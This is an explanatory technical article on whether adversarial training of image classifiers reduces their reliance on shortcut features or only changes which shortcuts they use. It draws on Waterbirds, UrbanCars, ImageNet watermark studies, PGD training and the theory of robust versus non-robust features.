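# Does adversarial training reduce an image classifier's reliance on shortcuts, or only change which shortcuts it uses?

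## Shortcuts, adversarial training and the question between them

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "waterbird" or "pneumonia". Training on labelled images adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into a label, to lower a loss that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. The network can learn to use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that exist only because of how someone collected the images. A rule based on such an accidental pattern is a shortcut. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters each image so that the network does worse on it, and the network then learns from the altered image. Researchers developed this method to make classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering. Published results disagree on whether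 it also makes them rely less on shortcuts.

### Birds on water and on land

The running example is Waterbirds, a small dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds are on land backgrounds, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

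The bill, the feet and the outline of the body are core features, which are properties of the image that determine the label under the intended task. The background is a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In statistical terms, the label is independent of the spurious features given the core features (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*). Once you know that the bird is a gull, knowing that there is a lake behind it doesn't help you label it. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution (the population of images that the training set samples) but fails when an incidental correlation in that distribution breaks. For example, the rule "water behind the bird, therefore waterbird" fails for a gull in a bamboo forest.

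Average accuracy can almost completely hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network (one that scans the image with small learned filters), on Waterbirds with standard training. It reached 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. When they trained the same architecture on the same images with a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was still 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 21.3%. Training settings can therefore strongly affect how much a network relies on a shortcut present in the data.

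*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account that most later work builds on. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes. The intended solution keeps working after the change. Ordinary testing doesn't separate the two because it uses only images from the same distribution. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons in the other two corners. A network could classify these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location, and a test on similarly arranged pictures cannot show which rule it uses. The network trained in the paper had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted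 the label.

They argue that a network learns whichever solution is easiest, which depends on the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimiser. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have learned the location shortcut. Adversarial training changes the loss and, in effect, the data, so there is good reason to expect it to change which rule is easiest to learn. But their argument does not imply that the new rule will be the intended one.

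### Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task

If the task were to name the habitat in the picture, the background would be the core feature and the bird a spurious one, as Steinmann and colleagues point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). They also separate correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from correlations that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A network can exploit either. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", so anyone who wants to count shortcuts has to state the task first.

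Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest radiographs from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia labels with an AUC of 0.861 (the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing). The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

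To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana supplied only 39 positive cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the direction of the change is clear. Nobody disputes that relying on a metal token is a shortcut, because the token is not part of pneumonia.

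Texture is harder to classify as a shortcut than background is. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, accordingly list texture, along with background, as a non-essential feature. But skin is part of the elephant, unlike the savannah behind it. There is almost no case for calling texture spurious in aerial photographs, because classes such as farmland and housing are largely surface patterns. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that networks trained on such photographs relied on texture more than networks for everyday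 objects or medical images did.

They also dispute how much networks rely on texture. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy on everyday objects. When they destroyed local shape by cutting the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept 28%. The disagreement is therefore about both whether texture is spurious and how much networks use it. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture, that counts as a reduction in shortcut use only if one has already decided that texture should not count for the task at hand.

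### The min-max objective and one training step

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their concern was adversarial examples, images that look unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. They wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

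Here x is an image, y its label, 𝒟 the distribution they come from, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The perturbation δ consists of the numbers added to the pixel values, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. The inner part is a search for the allowed perturbation that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer part is a search for weights that keep the average loss low under these perturbations. With δ fixed at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

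Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One training step runs as follows.

1. Take an image and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
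3. Move every pixel value by 2 in that direction. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, set it back to the limit; this is the projection.
4. Repeat the gradient computation and the move until there have been seven moves in all.
5. Keep the resulting image fixed, pair it with the original label, and update the weights to lower the loss on it.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and α for the step size, each move is

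$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a network that reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training reached 87.3% on unaltered images after adversarial training, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The result also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step instead of several small ones, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. A claim about "adversarially trained" models therefore needs to specify the attack settings used in training.

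Training on this objective protects the network only against perturbations inside 𝒮. A network with low adversarial loss on Waterbirds at a limit of 8 can still fail when a forest replaces the lake. The objective also has no term that distinguishes bird from background, so the attack raises the loss through whatever pixels the network currently depends on, core or spurious.

### Threat model, budget and norm

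The set 𝒮 is the threat model, the set of changes the adversary may make. In most work it contains every perturbation whose size, measured in a chosen norm, is at most the budget ε. The examples below use pixel values from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, three per pixel.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value in the image. With a budget of 0.03 (about 8 steps out of 255), the adversary can shift all 150,528 values by 0.03. This can add faint grain to the whole picture and disrupt fine detail everywhere, but it cannot make any one spot look very different.

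The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With a budget of 1, the adversary can turn one value from black to white, change a hundred values by 0.1 each, or change ten thousand by 0.01 each. It can make large changes to one region, but this leaves less of the budget for the others.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A budget of 1 still allows one value to change fully from black to white, but a hundred values can now change by only 0.01 each. Spreading the change over more values doesn't increase the total, so the best attack tends to concentrate it on the few pixels where the loss is most sensitive.

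Converting a perturbation limit from one norm to another can change which perturbations it allows. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares norms by multiplying the ℓ∞ limit by the square root of the number of input dimensions to get the ℓ2 limit. For a 224-by-224-pixel RGB image and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the ℓ2 limit is about 12.2. Both limits allow faint noise across the whole image, but the ℓ2 limit also allows an adversary to turn a seven-by-seven-pixel patch from solid black to solid white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

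The norm also determines whether attacking one feature protects another. Moayeri and colleagues observe that under ℓ1 or ℓ2 limits, the more the adversary perturbs the background, the less it can perturb the bird. Under an ℓ∞ limit it can perturb both as much as the limit allows, and much of the theory depends on this difference between the norms.

### One name for two procedures

The literature also uses "adversarial" for a method thateliminates information about a known shortcut from a network's internal features. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, count adversarial learning among the ways to separate information about the task from information about a confounder inside a network. This method leaves the images unchanged. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict a named attribute, such as the type of background,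 from the classifier's internal features, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. Someone has to know the shortcut beforehand and usually has to label it. Pixel perturbation needs no such knowledge, which is much of its appeal but also makes its effect on any given shortcut hard to predict. Below, "adversarial training" means training with small pixel perturbations unless stated otherwise.

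The adversaries that come up in later sections are these:

- An ℓ∞ adversary changes every pixel value by a small amount.
- An ℓ2 adversary divides a fixed Euclidean length of change among the pixels, evenly or in patches.
- An ℓ1 adversary makes large changes to a few pixels.
- An attribute adversary tries to recover a named spurious attribute from the classifier's features.
- An editing adversary alters what the picture shows, for instance by repainting the region that carries a suspected shortcut.

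### Where the pressure goes

Adversarial training penalises reliance on cues that a small perturbation can alter. If a network relies on such a cue, its loss rises and training shifts it towards other cues, which may be core features or shortcuts that the adversary cannot alter. In Waterbirds, a perturbation of 8 steps can scramble the fine barring of feathers, which is a core feature, but can hardly make a lake look like a forest. The network could then come to rely on the bird's outline or on the large blue area behind it, and either would satisfy the training objective.

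Geirhos and colleagues attributed adversarial examples partly to shortcut learning, since the tiny changes act on highly predictive patterns that people do not see. They also judged adversarially robust models somewhat closer to human vision. If shortcuts cause the vulnerability, adversarial training might remove them. However, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard models did. Wang and colleagues have since found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations lower reliance on spurious features, in theory and on synthetic data with a moderate bias. A model that relies less on one cue may therefore rely less on shortcuts overall, or it may have switched to another shortcut.

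The radiographs show how both could happen in one network. Zech and colleagues found that the metal token was only one of many traces of the hospital. On average, 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital, perhaps through subtle differences in acquisition or compression. Small perturbations might well mask those faint traces while leaving the solid, bright token visible. The network would then lose dozens of ways to recognise the hospital but still recognise it just as well from the token.

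## What would count as less reliance overall, and what as a change of shortcut

Testing whether adversarial training makes a model rely less on shortcuts requires a measure of reliance. The one used here is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when a tester breaks one cue and keeps everything else in the image the same. If A is the model's accuracy on intact images and A_i its accuracy with cue i broken, then

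$$R_i = \frac{A - A_i}{A}$$

Suppose a model labels 90% of birds correctly in their usual surroundings and 72% after a tester replaces the backgrounds. It has lost a fifth of its accuracy, so its reliance on background is 0.2. Overall reliance is the list of these values for all the shortcuts tested, so comparing two models means comparing their lists.

Burgert and colleagues report the share of accuracy that remains after a cue is disrupted; the figures here give the share lost. Their ordinary ResNet-50, which depended far more on local shape than on texture, lost 17% of its accuracy when they disrupted the overall outline of objects and 8% when they removed colour. The same architecture with a newer training recipe lost 38% for local shape, 13% for texture, 6% for outline and 5% for colour, less than the ordinary model on all four cues. Shape is a core feature for most everyday objects,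 so only some of these cues could be shortcuts.

### Ways to break a cue

A tester can either remove a cue or make it disagree with the label. Removing a cue only takes information away, while a conflicting cue misleads the model and can push accuracy on a two-class task below the 50% expected from guessing. Results from the two kinds of test are therefore on different scales and should not be mixed in one list. Burgert and colleagues also object to measuring reliance with cue-conflict images, because the model may follow a cue for being more conspicuous, even if it could do without that cue on normal images.

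The number of classes also matters. A model that falls from 96% to 50% accuracy on a two-class task is doing no better than chance, yet its R is only 0.48. When Burgert and colleagues compare datasets, they rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and accuracy on intact images is 1. This rescaling isn't needed to compare two models on the same test unless their starting accuracies differ a lot.

It is rarely possible to change one component of a photograph and keep everything else the same. Burgert and colleagues used a smoothing filter to suppress texture, but by their measurements it left about half of the fine detail and removed about a fifth of the edge structure. Datasets that paste objects onto backgrounds avoid this problem, because the experimenter can swap one component without altering the rest.

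Redundant shortcuts are harder to detect. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs to which he added eight artificial cues, each of which usually agreed with the label. Randomising any one cue rarely changed a prediction, because the network could still use the other seven. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts. A test that measured the change in the network's output scores found all eight. The many traces of the hospital in the chest radiographs were redundant in the same way.

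Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define reliance on a cue as the drop in the predicted class's score when they remove the cue from an otherwise matched image, even if the predicted label stays the same. A careful test measures both the accuracy loss and the score change, and disrupts cues together as well as one at a time.

### Four outcomes

Take a standard model and an adversarially trained one, test both on the same shortcuts, and subtract the first list from the second. There are four possible results:

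- **Overall reduction:** reliance falls on at least one shortcut and rises on none.
- **Substitution:** reliance falls on some shortcuts and rises on others.
- **General increase:** reliance rises on at least one shortcut and falls on none.
- **No change:** no difference is larger than the noise.

A difference counts as a rise or fall only if it is larger than the variation expected from retraining with a new random seed or drawing new test images. The two models should also have similar accuracy on intact images, since a model that is already inaccurate on these has little accuracy left to lose when the images are altered.

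Some reliance on a spurious feature can be optimal for the training distribution, for instance when the bird in a photo is blurred and the lake behind it is not. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) therefore compares each model's reliance with that of an optimal classifier. The four outcomes don't require this comparison because they depend only on the difference between two models trained on the same data.

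### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard design for testing several shortcuts at once. It named the change from one shortcut to another after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Their dataset UrbanCars extends the idea of Waterbirds to two shortcuts. The task is to label a car as an urban type (such as a sedan or hatchback) or a country type (such as a pickup or van). Li and colleagues cut cars out of photographs, pasted each one at the centre of an urban or country scene, and placed a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the 8,000 training images, the background and the second object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images. The test set contains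 all eight combinations of car, background and object in equal numbers.

A standard ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on the training mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was uncommon for the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. In that last case it was right only 28.4% of the time, far worse than guessing.

They then trained the same network with more than a dozen other methods. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. JTT and EIIL look for shortcuts by training a first model for one or two passes through the training data (epochs) and studying its mistakes. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, uses labels for the shortcut to focus training on the group on which the model performs worst. The table shows some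 of Li and colleagues' results and describes each outcome in the terms defined above.

| Training method | Accuracy on training mix (%) | Loss, uncommon background | Loss, uncommon object | Loss, both uncommon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | baseline |
| Mixup | 98.3 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 | small overall reduction |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 | substitution |
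| JTT, first model trained 1 epoch | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 | substitution |
| EIIL, first model trained 1 epoch | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 | substitution |
| EIIL, first model trained 2 epochs | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 | substitution |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | substitution |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 | substitution |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | overall reduction |
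| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | overall reduction |

The pattern is clearest for group DRO. With labels for one shortcut, it nearly removed reliance on that shortcut but more than doubled reliance on the other. All four label-based methods tested had this effect, to different degrees.

The two EIIL rows differ only in how long the first model trained, but the side effect moved from the object to the background. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which a standard network learns the two cues. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background label 82.6% of the time and the object label 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A method that infers the shortcut from a model early in training therefore finds whichever cue dominates at that point.

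JTT's rise of 2.1 points on the object could be noise, because it corresponds to only two or three images. The test set has 500 images, and each single-shortcut loss is measured on about 125 of them. Li and colleagues averaged six training runs, which reduces noise from training but not from the small test set. The rises for CutMix, EIIL and group DRO are far too large for such noise to explain.

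### What a single score hides

The JTT row shows how a summary can mislead, because the loss on the object rose slightly while all three summaries improved. The average of the two single-shortcut losses fell from 13.3 to 10.7 points, the larger of the two fell from 15.3 to 13.3, and the loss with both cues uncommon fell from 69.2 to 40.1.

An average also depends on the chosen weights. JTT lowered the background loss by 7.2 points and raised the object loss by 2.1, so a weighted average improves only if the background gets more than about 23% of the weight. Even choosing equal weights means assuming that both correlations will break equally often where the model is used. The standard model would have been the better choice in a city where the streets look alike and the roadside objects vary.

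Worst-group accuracy has the same weakness. With two shortcuts, the worst group is nearly always the one where both cues are uncommon, so the score hardly reflects accuracy when only one is uncommon. Group DRO with object labels cut the loss on the group where both were uncommon by about 14 points but doubled the loss on uncommon backgrounds. Li and colleagues introduced their separate losses for this reason.

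Much of the newer work still reports worst-group accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) takes the minimum accuracy over all combinations of spurious attributes and uses UrbanCars to test multiple attributes. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that most debiasing methods had lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars than a plain linear classifier trained on the same frozen features. The lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether those methods increased reliance on shortcuts overall or replaced one shortcut with another.

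Scores from different papers are not comparable. For standard training on UrbanCars, Alavi reports 20.0% worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50, while Wang and Lu report 47.7% averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Anyone testing adversarial training needs to compare against a standard model trained under the same conditions.

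Simpler datasets let the experimenter vary the strength of the shortcuts. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source framework for comparing debiasing methods, includes FB-Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which both the digit colour and the background colour match the label 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses a similar dataset, Multi-Color MNIST. Experiments on these datasets take little compute, but coloured digits are very different from photographs.

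### Larger losses without more weight on the cue

Alavi showed that a model can substitute one shortcut for another without shifting its weight between them. In his simplified linear model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the correct label's score when it agrees with that label and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

Suppose the car itself counts for 3, the background for 2 and the second object for 4, and the model is right when the total is positive. On an image where only the second object points to the wrong class, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the model is right. If training makes the model ignore the background, the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the model is wrong. The weight on the second object is still 4, but the background no longer offsets it. On an image where both the background and the second object point to the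 wrong class, the same training raises the total from −3 to −1.

Making the classifier ignore a cue with weight s turns a correct prediction into an error exactly when the cue agreed with the label and the total was positive but no larger than s. The lowest total over all groups can only rise, so in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more shortcuts, even if accuracy falls in particular groups.

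Alavi found the same pattern in photographs. He added a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark, to a version of Waterbirds and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on it. Randomising the backgrounds in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark did not match the label fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When he randomised the watermark instead, accuracy on images where only the background was uncommon fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

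The extra errors affect anyone using the model, whatever their cause, so this still counts as substitution when the measure is accuracy. The two causes have different effects on the output score. If flipping the object moves the score by the same amount before and after training, the model has lost a compensating cue. If it moves the score more after training, the model has put more weight on the object. The distinction matters here because adversarial training may well suppress faint cues that had been compensating for a bold one.

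### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, a collection of over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare most image classifiers. Many of the training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because they came from carton sellers' websites, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. A ResNet-50 had 76% accuracy over all classes but 48% on cartons.

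ImageNet-W is a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a similar watermark overlaid on every image, made to measure reliance on the watermark. On it, the ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across a wide range of models, including some trained on billions of images, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7.

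The size of the effect depends heavily on the watermark. The version in ImageNet-W repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. When Li and colleagues wrote the numbers one to six in Chinese characters instead, the ResNet-50 lost only 6.1 points. A reliance value therefore depends on both the model and how the cue is manipulated.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" combined ImageNet-W with existing tests for texture and background, and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 in several ways. Training on images with randomised textures reduced the texture loss from 69.4 to 64.0 points but increased the carton gain from 30 to 36. Randomising backgrounds increased the carton gain by the same amount. According to the paper, both procedures leave the watermark legible and sometimes make it stand out more.

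This evidence is weaker than the UrbanCars evidence. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so six points in the carton class correspond to three images. With randomised backgrounds, the overall loss from the watermark shrank slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points, so the two measures of this shortcut are inconsistent.

### The last-layer ensemble, and the missing adversarial models

Li and colleagues observed that image edits meant to counter different shortcuts can work against each other, so they proposed a last-layer ensemble. It uses one shared feature extractor and trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, plus one for unedited images. A small classifier estimates which kind of change an incoming image shows, and the ensemble weights the final layers accordingly.

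On UrbanCars, this method cut all three losses to below 6 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the carton gain from 30 to 10 and also lowered the texture and background losses. But someone has to name the shortcuts beforehand, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify any that are left out. The tests also manipulate the same cues as the training edits, so good results are mostly to be expected.

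The Whac-A-Mole study provides a way to test whether adversarial training substitutes one shortcut for another, and good reason to expect some substitution, but none of its tables includes an adversarially trained model. The RobustViT entry, despite its name, is a vision transformer fine-tuned so that its predictions depend on the region containing the object. Neither Alavi nor Wang and Lu include a model trained on small pixel perturbations. The nearest case is a baseline in Alavi's study in which a second network learns to edit the training images. It improved on standard training by no more than the variation between runs.

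### One rise refutes a general claim, and no list proves it

The general claim that adversarial training reduces reliance on shortcuts covers every shortcut in the data, so a reliable increase in reliance on any one of them refutes it. That increase would not refute a narrower claim about a different shortcut, such as the claim that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture.

The CutMix results are an example of a reliable rise in shortcut reliance. Li and colleagues found that CutMix increased reliance on backgrounds on UrbanCars, ImageNet and Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell from 73.9% to 47.4%. Their explanation is that CutMix assigns labels in proportion to area, and the background usually fills more of the picture than the object does. A large effect on several datasets, with a plausible mechanism, is much harder to dismiss than the three-carton result.

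Evidence for the general claim accumulates more slowly. Suppose researchers could draw three shortcuts at random from all those in a dataset, and found that reliance rose on none of them. At the 95% confidence level, reliance could still have risen on up to 63% of the full set. If they drew ten and reliance rose on none, the limit would be 26%. In practice, researchers cannot draw at random, because they test the shortcuts they have already noticed.

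The ImageNet watermark went unnoticed for years, even though the dataset is one of the most closely studied in the field. This may be because the watermark sits on top of the carton, so maps of the image regions that influence the network's prediction cannot separate the two. *Mark My Words* (2023) later found that these watermarks also affect predictions for many other ImageNet classes.

Success on tested shortcuts may not carry over to others, either. In the experiment with eight artificial cues, Alavi trained a network to ignore four of them. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42 points across the groups of images where only some of the other four cues disagreed with the label, and it rose in none of them.

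Testing a method on a shortcut that its developers did not know about, or deliberately set aside, gives stronger evidence about overall reliance. Developers choose settings that do well on the tests they run, so part of any success on those tests comes from that choice. The watermark provides such a test for every method that predates its discovery. Whether developers knew about a shortcut matters less for adversarial training, because they usually tune it against pixel attacks rather than shortcut benchmarks. But if someone picks a perturbation budget because it gave the best background score, that benchmark is no longer an independent test.

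### Encoded or used

A network can come to rely more on a shortcut either by learning to detect a cue it previously ignored or by giving more weight to a cue its internal features already encoded. To test whether the features encode a cue, researchers usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from them. If the probe succeeds on images where the cue and the label are uncorrelated, the features encode the cue, but the network may not use it to classify images.

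In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count simple shapes, then compared probe accuracy with the effect of replacing internal activations from one image with those from another. In the last layers, a probe could predict the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, yet replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activations could change the answer from one object to two. This was one small model on an artificial task, but it is enough to rule out treating probe accuracy as a measure of reliance.

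Interventions inside the network can also miss a cue's effect. Wang and Lu replaced the features at a cue's location with those from a matched image without the cue. This undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but mostly failed to do so from roughly 60% of the way through the network, even though the cue was still affecting the output. Changing the image itself is the better test of reliance because it doesn't require choosing a layer. A probe can then help explain the result.

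If an adversarially trained model relies more on backgrounds than a standard model, and a probe reads the background equally well from both, adversarial training has probably changed how much weight the model gives the background. If the probe succeeds only on the adversarially trained model, that model has probably learned something new. Retraining only the last layer is a further check, because it leaves the features fixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments with frozen ImageNet features, any rise in reliance on a shortcut had to come from cues that the features already encoded. On UrbanCars, one method retrained the whole network on a balanced subset of the training data, and another retrained only the last layer on the same subset. When the subset was balanced for the object alone, the background loss rose from 15.4 points to 60.2 with full retraining and to 19.1 with last-layer retraining.

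The same check can show whether a network has learned the core features at all. On his version of Waterbirds, Alavi recovered a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% by retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. On the cats and dogs with four artificial cues, he used a network trained from scratch, and retraining its last layer reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. That network had hardly learned to recognise the animals, so reweighting its features could not have replaced the shortcuts.

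## What theory predicts for each kind of pixel perturbation

The effect of adversarial training on a shortcut should depend on the size of the perturbation needed to reverse the cue and on the norm used to measure that size.

### Robust and non-robust features

The usual starting point comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, for instance one that measures how furry the picture looks. With the two labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation in the allowed set 𝒮:

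$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss. Under attack, a non-robust feature can indicate the wrong label, so relying on it raises the adversarial loss.

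To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A person might therefore see a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. In a harder version, they assigned all dogs to one wrong class, all cats to another, and so on, so that the visible features consistently predicted the wrong class. A network trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images.

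Two papers criticize parts of this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that it leaves out adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one network and use no feature of the data, which Ilyas and colleagues had conceded was possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are, and questions whether a network can learn good representations from them alone. Neither objection weakens the prediction about shortcuts much, because that prediction needs only the narrower claim that adversarial training makes a network stop using cues the attack can reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports this claim in toy models, where the experimenter knows which features are non-robust. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those features in every setting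 tested, including settings in which the standard model had room for all of them and dropped none.

### A robust feature can be a shortcut

Whether a feature is robust in this sense depends on the size of the perturbation, not on the feature's relevance to the task. A lake behind a bird is a robust feature even though it is spurious, and the fine barring on the bird's feathers is a core feature that is not robust.

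*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the consequences with a model that can be solved exactly. The model has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and a large number d of weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean ηy, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them lies about four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.08 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.04y to −0.04y, which makes the same classifier wrong more than 99% of the time.

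Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training at this budget gives every weak feature a weight of zero. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

The proof holds regardless of which features are core and which are shortcuts. Suppose the strong feature is a visible sign of pneumonia and the weak ones are faint traces of the hospital's scanner. Adversarial training then removes thousands of shortcuts at once. Now suppose the strong feature is the background in Waterbirds, which also matches the label 95% of the time, and the weak ones are details of plumage. The standard classifier's accuracy would stay above 99% even if no background matched the label. After adversarial training, the classifier uses only the background, so it mislabels every gull shown against a forest.

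Tsipras and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that a feature helps a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack only if its average agreement with the label, |𝔼[y xᵢ]|, is at least ε. They checked this on handwritten fives and sevens, with single pixels as the features and ε = 0.2. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

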